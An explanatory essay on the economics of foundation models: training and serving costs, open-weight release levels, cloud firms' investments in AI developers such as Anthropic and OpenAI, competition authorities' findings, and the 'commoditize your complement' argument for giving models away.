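# Why large technology firms release foundation models, and whether open release builds an ecosystem advantage

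## Foundation models, open weights and the firms that compete

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence model that a developer trains once, at high cost, and that many users then adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on foundation models. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have spent heavily to build such models or to buy stakes in the companies that do. Some of them, most famously Meta, have also released open-weight models, as have Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Anyone may download an open-weight model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, free of charge, and can then run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access to the model instead.

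The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University study by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021). They chose "foundation" because the model is unfinished and serves as the common base for many specific products. Most of the training needs no human labelling. To train BERT, a language model that Google later used in its search engine, the developers hid words in ordinary sentences and adjusted the weights until the model filled the gaps well. With enough text and computing power, models gained abilities that nobody had trained them for. GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, could attempt a new task after reading a plain description of it. Sharing a common base is also a risk, because every product built on a foundation model inherits its flaws.

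### What a model costs

The end product of training is a file of numbers. A second copy of the file costs almost nothing, as with a film or a piece of software, and nearly all the expense lies in making the first. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) separates a large fixed cost of training, a much smaller cost for each specially tuned version, and a low cost for each use. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost of answering one query and q the number of queries, then the average cost of a query is

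F/q + c.

Suppose the fixed cost F is $500 million and the marginal cost c is one cent per query. The developer's average cost per query is then 51 cents over a billion queries and 1.5 cents over a hundred billion. A newcomer with few customers therefore faces a far higher average cost than an established seller, which is one reason the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, predicts that a few companies will dominate the market.

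The $500 million is roughly what OpenAI spent in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released, according to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. That was about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion it spent that year on computing for research and development. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models it never released. Denain and Wu also estimate that final runs took about 23% of the research computing budget at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The estimates cover only three companies and depend on assumptions about chip prices and how busy the chips were. Still, in all three cases F is several times larger than the cost of the run that produces the finished model, and much of it pays for finding out what works, so a competitor who can learn that from someone else saves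 a good part of the money.

The other term, c, is small but never zero, because every word a model writes takes computation on expensive chips. At large volumes the bill runs to billions of dollars. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during the four months of 2025 in which GPT-5 was its leading model, and spent about $4 billion of it on computing to answer paying and free users. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which draws on the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's position looks more comfortable, but the figures are not directly comparable, because the OpenAI estimate includes the cost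 of free users and Anthropic's serving cost leaves most of it out. Anthropic's whole bill for computing and infrastructure in that half-year was $8.95 billion, most of which went on training, research and internal use.

A model also becomes outdated quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 after four months, and Sevilla and colleagues estimate the gross profit over that time at around $2 billion, well short of the $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. They warn that research spending cannot be cleanly assigned to one model, and some of that work will also have helped later models. Even so, a developer has only a short time to earn back F from any single model.

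Open release shifts the cost of running a model from its developer to its users, who download the weights and run the model on machines they own or rent from someone else. The developer still pays for training, whereas the developer of a closed model pays for both and recovers the costs through its prices.

### Chips, cloud computing, models and applications

The money users spend on running models is revenue for the firms that supply the machines. The business has four main layers. Chip makers design the processors. Cloud companies put them into data centres and rent out the capacity. Model developers train foundation models, and application makers build the products people use. In the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) count training data and data tools as a fifth layer, between the cloud and the models.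 The positions of the eight most relevant firms are roughly as follows.

| Firm | Chips | Cloud computing | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Maia, for its own data centres | Azure | MAI, Phi | Copilot, Office |
| Google | TPU | Google Cloud | Gemini, Gemma | Search, Gemini app |
| Amazon | Trainium | Amazon Web Services | Nova | Alexa, online shop |
| Meta | MTIA, for its own use | Data centres, chiefly for its own use | Llama and its successors | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
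| Nvidia | GPUs, the most widely used AI chips | DGX Cloud | Nemotron | Driving and robotics software |
| OpenAI | Mostly from partners | Mostly from partners | GPT, gpt-oss | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | From Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD | From partners | Claude | Claude app, Claude Code |
| Alibaba | Hanguang | Alibaba Cloud | Qwen | Shopping and chat apps |

Frost and colleagues classified the business descriptions that American AI giants file with their regulator each year, and found that the average firm expanded from two of the five layers in the early 2000s to between three and four by the early 2020s. Alibaba markets itself as a supplier of the whole stack. OpenAI and Anthropic are the exceptions in the table. They build some of the strongest models but have little or no chip or cloud business, and are trying to secure computing capacity through partnerships.

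Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's investors. They and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell Claude to their own customers and offer models that compete with it (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the prospectus. Amazon and Google can therefore earn money when a rival's model does well, because the rival runs on their machines. A company that sells only models and applications has no such income, so cheap models threaten it more directly.

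### From app-only access to full publication

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from systems that only the developer can access to systems whose components are all public. Five levels are enough to describe competition between firms.

At the most closed of these, the public uses the model through an app and can only type a request and view the result. When Solaiman wrote, the image generator Midjourney worked this way, through a website and the chat service Discord.

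A developer can also sell access through a programming interface, or API, which lets other companies call the model from their own software. Anthropic offers Claude through both an app and an API. Individuals can pay a monthly subscription for the app, and many business customers pay by the token, a small unit of text. Because the weights stay private, Anthropic can log requests, cap usage, refuse a customer, and change or retire the model.

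Publishing the weights under a restrictive licence goes much further. Meta's Llama models are the best-known case. Anyone who accepts the terms can download them, run them, train them further and build commercial products on them. But Meta forbids some uses, and a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. In practice, that clause is aimed at a handful of Meta's largest rivals.

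A permissive licence puts few conditions on how people use a model. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and resell the work if they keep the legal notices. It did not publish their training data.

The most open developers release their training data and training code along with the weights, as Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, does for its OLMo models. Outsiders can see what the models were trained on and could, with enough computing power, repeat the training.

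The biggest difference on this scale is between offering a model through an API and letting people download it. Solaiman points out that a developer that hosts its model can track use and enforce limits, but once the weights are published, the developer can hardly trace misuse, and users can weaken or remove the built-in safety controls. The developer also cannot recall the copies. Plans for gradual release can fail too. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion through its own servers, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

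The largest open-weight models are free to download but too big for ordinary computers, so a company that wants to use one will often rent capacity from a cloud provider, perhaps one that competes with the model's developer.

Between 2018 and 2022, the years Solaiman surveyed, large companies mostly moved towards closed release, and small organisations founded on openness published most of the fully open models. Meta's OPT-175B, a language model that researchers could download, was an exception among the large firms. That pattern has since changed. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, cites Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 as costly general-purpose models that their makers let others download.

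### Why "open source" is a disputed label

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) found the phrase used both for models with public weights and for models with everything public. In software the term has a settled meaning. Source code is the text programmers write, and anyone who has it can read how the program works and rebuild it. Weights are a poor equivalent because people can run and alter them but cannot tell from them how the model was made, or rebuild it without the data and training code.

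The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written a definition of open-source AI. As Foster quotes it, users must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. Llama does not meet the first condition, because Meta forbids some uses and requires some companies to ask permission. The gpt-oss licence allows people to use, modify and share the models, but without the training data outsiders can study them only in part. OLMo comes much closer to meeting all four conditions.

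Critics call the gap between label and practice "open washing", meaning that a firm gets the goodwill that open source enjoys without offering what earned it. The criticism is sound where the purpose of openness is scrutiny, because someone checking whether a model has absorbed private records or a skewed picture of some group needs the training data, not just the weights. But Foster also argues that partial openness can matter a great deal economically. A company that can download a capable model, run it without a fee and train it on its own documents saves money and gains skill even if it never sees the original data. The dispute is partly about the purpose of the word "open", and the term "open-weight" avoids it by naming only what the developer has published.

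A single scale does not capture every aspect of openness. A model can have a generous licence and secret data, or public data and a licence that forbids commercial use, and it is not obvious which is more open. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) grades code and data component by component and scores licences by how restrictive they are. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), which came out of a meeting at Columbia University, compares such scores with scales and yes-or-no definitions.

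### Adaptation, derivatives and distillation

Few businesses use a foundation model without adapting it to a particular use. The simplest method is prompting, in which the user writes instructions and examples into the request without changing the weights. A company may also connect the model to tools, such as a search engine or its own database. In fine-tuning, the company continues training the model on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand past customer service answers, which changes its weights. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training because it needs less data, time and computing.

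Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them through the API, but the customer cannot move the fine-tuned version off the developer's servers. With open weights, the customer keeps the new version and can usually publish it.

A derivative is a published model made by altering another model's weights. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public site for sharing models, hosts several kinds: fine-tuned models; adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that work only with the original; merges, which combine the weights of several models into one; and quantized copies, which store each number with less precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. These kinds take very different amounts of effort, and a quantized copy may take only an afternoon. A high count of derivatives can therefore reflect either serious investment in a model or simple repackaging.

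Distillation trains one model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. It requires only the answers, not the weights, so it works on closed models too. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Denain and Wu note that such copying would fit MiniMax's spending, since a company that learns from others can skip experiments and put a larger share of its budget into final runs. They do not argue this strongly. Z.ai's share spent on final runs was similar to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's drops to about 12% when they leave out its video model, although that figure is an underestimate.

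A firm that publishes its weights gives away something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more and may stay competitive for only a few months. Anyone with the right hardware can then sell the model's answers for little more than the cost of running it, because they have no training costs to recover. Rivals can build on the weights as freely as customers can. The firm also gives up its ability to monitor, limit or withdraw the model. A firm that keeps its weights private retains that ability, but a competitor may get ahead while it tests the model. The open questions are whether releasing weights pays off for the firm and how competition affects safety.

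## Why Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta paid for foundation models

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta made large profits before any of them had a foundation model to sell. They paid for models mainly to sell more of their existing products, or to keep a rival from coming between them and their customers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon each bought shares in another developer and also built their own models. Meta, which has no large cloud business, mostly built its own.

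### Microsoft

Microsoft earns most of its money from work software, such as Word, Excel and Teams, and from Azure, its cloud service. In the quarter to September 2026, Azure brought in $33.17 billion of the company's $92.28 billion in revenue and had grown 48% in a year, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). A strong model helps both businesses, because Microsoft can charge extra for Copilot, its assistant in Office and Windows, and can sell the model itself to Azure customers, who then tend to rent storage and computing as well. If Google had controlled the best model, some of those customers would have had a reason to move to Google's cloud and office software.

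Microsoft invested in foundation models before building its own. It invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and $10 billion in January 2023. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority investigated the partnership, and its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) redacts the size of another investment, from March 2021, but gives $13 billion as the total for the three, which leaves $2 billion. These figures include money Microsoft had promised but not yet paid. It told shareholders that it had committed $13 billion and had paid over $11.6 billion by the end of September 2025, as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*.

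In return Microsoft got an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, a share of its revenue, and the exclusive right to supply its computing. OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure, so a company that wanted GPT models from a cloud provider had to come to Microsoft. The two firms loosened this in January 2025, when Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on most new computing capacity, and largely abandoned it in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) lists the current terms:

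- OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud. They still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot supply what they need and chooses not to.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but other firms can now get one too.
- OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own.

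Microsoft also kept its 27% stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news that its licence would no longer be exclusive, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly. Investors seem to have valued the exclusivity, although one day's price movement is weak evidence of how much.

For years, Microsoft's own models were small or specialised, such as the Phi family. In March 2024 it hired much of the staff of the chatbot start-up Inflection and put Inflection's co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, in charge of a division called Microsoft AI, which now makes the MAI models. These models give Microsoft a fallback if OpenAI falters or its OpenAI licence runs out. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had claimed in 2023 that the company had the rights, people and computing to carry on if OpenAI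 disappeared overnight.

All of these sums are small beside what Microsoft spends on data centres. Its capital spending, meaning money for long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, was $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, and it expected $50 billion in the next, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. Two years earlier, it spent $19 billion in a quarter. The $11.6 billion that OpenAI had received equals a little over three weeks of capital spending at the 2026 rate. The $45.2 billion also exceeds Azure's revenue for the quarter, though the comparison is a little unfair because Microsoft has said that about half of such spending goes on sites it expects to use for 15 years or more.

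### Google

Google sells advertising beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to search. Google therefore had more income at risk than Microsoft or Amazon. In early 2023, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. Google responded by placing AI-written summaries, which it calls AI Overviews, at the top of its own results page, and later by showing advertisements in them. Microsoft's search and advertising revenue rose only 12% in the year to September 2026, so Bing has not displaced Google. Google probably has more to lose from people who ask ChatGPT instead of using a search engine.

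Google built more of what it needed for foundation models itself than the other three firms did. It announced its first machine-learning chip, the TPU, in 2016, and it also has a cloud business, the Gemini models and a search engine that can bring them to billions of people. The chips matter because writing an answer takes more computation than fetching a list of links, and Google has to absorb that cost on every query. Google has also paid heavily for people. In 2024 it made a deal with the chatbot start-up Character.ai, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, that brought back Noam Shazeer, a former Google engineer who became one of three leaders of Gemini.

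Yet Google also finances a competitor, Anthropic. It had invested $2.55 billion by January 2025 and has since agreed to invest much more. A March 2026 deal lets it buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. The amount it buys is deducted from a $20 billion allowance of convertible notes, loans that the lender can swap for shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic reaching revenue targets.

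Google will own 13.7% of Anthropic after the listing, according to the amended prospectus of November 2026, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. At the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic was asking, the stake would be worth between $125 billion and $140 billion. The shares carry no votes, but they would let Google benefit financially even if Claude beats Gemini. Google also gets a very large customer for its TPUs. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is bigger than its commitment to Amazon and runs over fewer years, even though Anthropic describes Amazon as its main provider.

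### Amazon

Amazon's interest in foundation models came from its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. Companies that use AI need a lot of computing. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Amazon had no model of similar standing, and OpenAI's models ran only on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. If large companies had decided they needed GPT, some of them would have moved their data and software to Microsoft along with their AI work.

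Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and doubled that in November 2024. Reports on Anthropic's prospectus give different figures for the total since then. NDTV Profit gives $13 billion, with an option to invest another $20 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* gives about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion still to come, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) cites Amazon's quarterly report for the same $18 billion. Both versions add up to $33 billion, and they differ by $5 billion, the size of one of Amazon's instalments, so they most likely count the same deal before and after an instalment. The $18 billion figure is safer because Amazon reported it.

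The size of Amazon's stake is just as unclear. Press accounts of the October prospectus describe a cap of 12%, but the amended version puts Amazon's stake at 14.7% after the listing, worth between $135 billion and $150 billion. The two percentages are presumably calculated on different bases. Amazon could have held 23.8% if all its notes had converted into shares, but it chose not to waive the cap. Like Google, Amazon has no vote, and it has no seat on Anthropic's board.

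Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock, a marketplace where AWS customers can use models from many developers under one account. DoorDash built its voice assistant this way. AWS bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the developer, and Google and Microsoft do the same on their own clouds. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue, about $7.8 billion, came through the three cloud firms, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic's payments to resellers of all kinds were $2.7 billion higher than in the first half of 2025. If nearly all of that increase went to the cloud firms, they kept around a third of what their customers paid for Claude. Amazon can earn such fees on any popular model in Bedrock, so it needs at least one very good model there and cares less about who made it.

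Anthropic also works with Amazon's chip designers on Trainium, Amazon's alternative to Nvidia's processors, and trains Claude on it. A chip maker learns a lot from a customer that pushes its product to the limit. Amazon has also built a data centre campus, Rainier, for Anthropic's work. Amazon sells its own Nova models through Bedrock too, which gives it a cheaper option for customers and some protection if its relationship with Anthropic deteriorates.

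### Meta

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Better models help it choose which posts and ads to show, write ads for small businesses, and run Meta AI, an assistant inside its apps. Meta charges customers separately for almost none of this, so any gain comes from people spending more time in the apps and advertisers paying higher prices.

Meta is unusually vulnerable because people reach its apps on phones whose software Apple or Google controls. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps, and Meta's finance chief estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Meta's annual reports list its dependence on Android and iOS among the risks to its business. If people start using an assistant from Apple, Google or OpenAI to search, shop and send messages, Meta could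 become dependent on another product it doesn't control. Google also competes with Meta for advertisers.

Meta therefore built its own models and the data centres to run them, and for some years gave the models away. It told investors to expect capital spending of up to $145 billion in 2026, about eight times what Amazon has put into Anthropic since 2023. Only part of Meta's spending is for foundation models, because it also covers equipment for ranking posts and advertisements, which Meta would need anyway. In 2025 Meta also paid a reported $14 billion or so for just under half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work.

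If the models disappoint, Microsoft, Google and Amazon can rent spare chips to other companies. Meta would have to find customers first, because it uses its data centres chiefly for itself.

### How an investment comes back as cloud revenue

When cloud firms invest in AI developers, the developers often promise to spend money on the investor's cloud. In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spending $4 billion on AWS over five years. By early 2025 Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google. Critics call these deals circular because the same money seems to return to the investor.

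Suppose a cloud firm buys $4 billion of new shares in a developer, and the developer spends $4 billion on the firm's cloud over the next five years. Suppose also that each dollar of computing costs the firm 60 cents to supply, in chips, buildings, electricity and staff. The table compares this deal with a sale to an ordinary customer, and with a deal in which the firm pays for its shares in cloud credits (the right to use $4 billion of computing) instead of cash.

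| Over five years, $ billion | Ordinary customer | Investment in cash | Investment in credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud firm pays for shares | 0 | −4.0 | 0 |
| Cloud firm receives for computing | +4.0 | +4.0 | 0 |
| Cost of supplying the computing | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Net cash | +1.6 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Shares received, at purchase price | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Cloud revenue reported | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

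In both investment cases the cloud firm gets $4 billion of shares for $2.4 billion in cash. It also reports an extra $800 million a year in cloud revenue, which adds one percentage point to first-year growth for a business selling $80 billion a year. The firm does not record the $4 billion as an expense, because it has exchanged money for shares. Credits are safer for the investor than cash, because if the developer fails after two years, having used $1.6 billion of credits, the cloud firm loses only the $960 million it spent supplying them.

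The saving is smaller than it looks when chips are scarce, because the firm could have sold the developer's computing to somebody else for $4 billion, so the shares cost it $4 billion. In 2023 and 2024 the cloud firms were short of chips, and one of them wrote internally that it was turning start-ups away. Discounts also reduce the margin. If they are so large that each dollar of revenue costs 80 cents to supply, the net outlay rises to $3.2 billion.

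Microsoft counts what OpenAI pays for computing as cloud revenue but records its share of OpenAI's losses under "other income", which Azure's growth figures don't include. In the quarter to September 2025 Microsoft recorded a net loss of $3.09 billion on OpenAI, from which Windows Central inferred that OpenAI had lost about $11.5 billion that quarter. A year later Microsoft reported a net gain of $207 million.

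The cloud revenue in the example proves that the developer used the computing, but not that anybody outside the circle wanted what the developer made with it. Evidence of that demand has to come from the developer's own sales, and Anthropic's rose sharply relative to its computing bill between 2025 and 2026. In the first half of 2025 its revenue was $1.16 billion and its bill for computing and infrastructure was $2.33 billion, so customers covered half the bill and investors the rest. A year later revenue was nearly twice the bill. The number of organisations paying Anthropic $100,000 or more a year had grown from under 1,000 to almost 12,000, as Hindustan Times reports. Zvi Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it.

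The charge that investors are paying for their own revenue was therefore reasonable for Anthropic in early 2025 but is weak for its 2026 results. However, Anthropic describes the cloud firms as customers as well as investors, so some of its revenue must come from them, and the reports on the prospectus do not list that revenue separately.

Future revenue is much less certain. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at about $800 billion, nearly twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The minimums include $44.9 billion for Microsoft and larger sums for Google and Amazon. Anthropic cannot cancel the Amazon contract unless Amazon seriously breaches it, and must pay the difference if it uses less than it promised. The chip company Broadcom is also lending to Anthropic, through $42 billion of notes that cover chip rent and add 9% interest to the debt each year.

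Cloud firms report such contracts as a backlog of future sales. Microsoft's backlog stood at $677 billion in September 2026, up 73% in a year, and Anthropic's minimum would make up around 7% of it. A signed contract is good evidence that a developer expects demand, but whether the developer can pay in 2033 depends on customers it does not have yet.

The rise in the value of their shares has so far mattered more to the investors than cloud revenue. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and will hold shares worth at least $135 billion if the listing price holds. In Anthropic's accounts, the rise in value appears as a loss. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was a non-cash charge for the rising value of the notes and similar instruments that its investors held.

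### What the competition authorities found

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over internal documents about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They gave no view on whether anyone had broken the law and did not identify which company had written what, so most of the findings refer only to "at least one partnership".

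The staff found exclusivity terms that went beyond OpenAI's public tie to Azure. At least one contract effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model through its own API before the model was ready on the partner's cloud, or from keeping a better version for its own customers. One cloud firm said it had asked for equal treatment on terms including price, features and salespeople's commissions. Together with spending commitments, such terms increase what the developer would lose by moving to another cloud.

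The cloud firms also learned about their partners. One received weekly revenue figures and customer numbers for its partner's API. Some engineers worked inside the other company, and one firm described this as the main way of passing on technical knowledge. At least one planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's model, a permitted form of distillation. Another described the partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for what AI developers would need from data centres. All three cloud firms build competing models, so this information is worth more to them than to an ordinary investor.

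The staff found that the cloud firms had some control over their partners through rights to be consulted, advance notice of major decisions and, in Microsoft's case, an observer seat on OpenAI's board that it no longer holds. At least some companies had considered having the cloud firm buy its partner outright.

The FTC's commissioners disagreed about these partnerships. Lina Khan, then the chair, argued that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of inputs they need. Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, partly agreed and partly disagreed with the staff report in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025). Ferguson became chair a few days later.

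The CMA had a narrower question, because British law lets it review a deal only if one company has gained a new level of control over another. It opened its inquiry in December 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him four days later. The board had not told Microsoft about the dismissal beforehand, which suggests that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. But the CMA suspected that Microsoft had helped get Altman reinstated, which suggests that it had some control.

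In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, short of control, and had held some influence since 2019. It based this partly on OpenAI having become less dependent on Microsoft's computing during the inquiry. The CMA said its conclusion did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. Too much time had passed for it to review the influence Microsoft acquired in 2019. The CMA therefore did not rule on how the partnership affected competition.

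The companies have since changed the arrangements that both inquiries describe. Azure's exclusivity has ended, which removes the CMA's most obvious worry, that Microsoft could keep OpenAI's best models from rival clouds. The cloud firms' access to information is still a problem. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they can see its prices and commercial terms, and might favour their own models.

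### Defence and attack

A firm invests offensively to win new sales and defensively to protect existing ones. These motives are hard to separate in practice because the same model can win one customer and keep another, but establishing each motive requires different evidence.

The companies' own documents support the offensive motive most strongly for the cloud firms. The FTC staff obtained one firm's list of reasons for its partnership, which put the developer's large cloud commitment first. Another firm saw little risk of loss, because it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. Microsoft's results also support this motive, since Azure grew 48% in a year. This is better evidence than a press release, but the FTC staff chose the extracts, and the growth figure doesn't distinguish sales that a model brought in from sales Microsoft would have made anyway.

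The same documents also contain defensive reasons. One cloud firm wanted to keep a leading developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips. One called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model could compete. At another, executives agreed that it made no sense to pay for both a partner and a model of their own. All three cloud firms ended up paying for both, probably because they feared depending on a partner.

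For Google and Meta the defensive motive looks stronger. Google changed its most profitable page in response to chatbots, a serious step for any company, although it was also expanding what it could sell through its cloud business. Meta plainly describes the danger of depending on other companies' platforms in its annual reports, and its sales of AI products are too small to explain spending on this scale. Companies tend to list every possible risk in annual reports, so these warnings are only modest evidence. But the $10 billion that Apple's change was expected to cost Meta was a large and recent loss, and Meta had good reason to pay to avoid another.

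## The argument for giving away an expensive model

The usual explanation for giving away the weights of an expensive model is that the firm also sells something people buy more of when models are cheap. The idea comes from the software business, where large companies paid programmers to write free programs long before foundation models existed.

### Commoditize your complement

In *Strategy Letter V*, Joel Spolsky (2002), a software developer who had worked at Microsoft, uses basic economics to explain why companies that answer to shareholders were spending millions on open-source software. Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, as with cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. For example, if the best restaurant in a small town runs a two-for-one offer, the local babysitters can charge more that night. A company therefore gains when its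 complements are cheap. They are cheapest when many competitors sell near-identical versions, because competition pushes the price down to roughly the cost of supply. Spolsky calls this the commodity price, and he thinks smart companies try to "commoditize" their complements.

His best example is the personal computer. Microsoft supplied the operating system for IBM's PC but took care not to give IBM an exclusive licence, then sold the same system to Compaq and hundreds of other manufacturers that had copied IBM's design. The manufacturers competed until making PCs brought little profit. Cheap PCs sold in large numbers, and they needed Microsoft's system. IBM later used the same method as it became a consulting company. It paid to develop free business software because companies that install such software hire consultants.

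Spolsky doubted some of his own examples. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell server software, but the servers sold poorly, and he admitted that Netscape's managers may have just gone along with what their programmers wanted. Sun made computers, but it also developed Java, which lets the same program run on any manufacturer's machine and so made Sun's computers easier to replace. He also thought hardware firms would struggle to turn software into a commodity. He could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and notice no difference, but a single unfamiliar keyboard shortcut put him off a free browser he otherwise preferred.

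That last doubt matters for Nvidia and the cloud firms, which sell hardware or rent it out. Rickard argues in *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era* that hardware now commoditizes software, the reverse of the earlier situation. For foundation models he is at least partly right. Changing models on Amazon's Bedrock is easier than teaching an office to use a new word processor, though it is harder for a company that has fine-tuned a model. But if models are interchangeable, cheap ones could raise a firm's sales of computing without giving it a lasting hold over the people who build on its model.

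Gwern's essay *Laws of Tech* collects dozens of similar cases and describes them as contests between firms at different layers of a product. A smartphone needs chips, an operating system, apps and a network, and no rule determines how their suppliers divide the customer's money. A firm that dominates one layer keeps more of that money if the other layers are full of competitors too small to challenge it. Owning every layer would have the same effect but cost far more.

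Gwern sees the same pattern in AI. Firms that sell advertising or hardware publish many models, while firms that sell access to models publish few. His cautionary example is Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. It hoped to sell hosting and customisation, which are complements of a free model, but it had no advantage in supplying either. Customers went to cheap hosting companies and specialised competitors such as NovelAI, and Stability did not release its final 2024 model.

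### Four premises and a worked example

For a firm that releases a foundation model, the argument rests on four premises:

1. The model is a complement of something the firm sells.
2. Free release lowers the price of using models.
3. The added use brings money to the firm's own product.
4. That money exceeds the cost of training, the fees the firm gives up and the help it gives to rivals.

Suppose a cloud firm earns a profit of 1 on every task that customers run on its machines. Customers pay 10 per task, mostly to the developer of a closed model, and run 100 tasks. The cloud firm then spends 120 on training its own model and publishes the weights. The price falls to 4 and customers run 250 tasks. The firm's profit rises from 100 to 250, and the gain of 150 covers the training cost with 30 to spare. Customers still spend 1,000 in total, so the extra 150 comes out of the 900 that used to go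 elsewhere.

The result changes if some of the new tasks run on other firms' machines, or if somebody else pays for the training.

| Who releases the model | New tasks the firm serves | Added profit | Training cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, which serves every new task | 150 | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| The firm, but rival clouds take 60% of new tasks | 60 | 60 | 120 | −60 |
| Another developer, and rival clouds take 60% | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
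| Another developer, and the firm serves every new task | 150 | 150 | 0 | 150 |

To break even, the firm has to serve at least 80% of the new tasks. It also needs customers to respond strongly to the lower price. If they ran 200 tasks instead of 250, the firm would lose 20 even with no competition from other clouds. If the firm had been earning a fee of 1 for reselling the closed model on each of the original 100 tasks, losing all those fees would turn a gain of 30 into a loss of 70.

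In every case the firm does better when someone else trains the model. Cloud providers as a group gain 150 from a release that costs 120, but no single provider would pay for it unless it expected to serve at least 80% of the new tasks.

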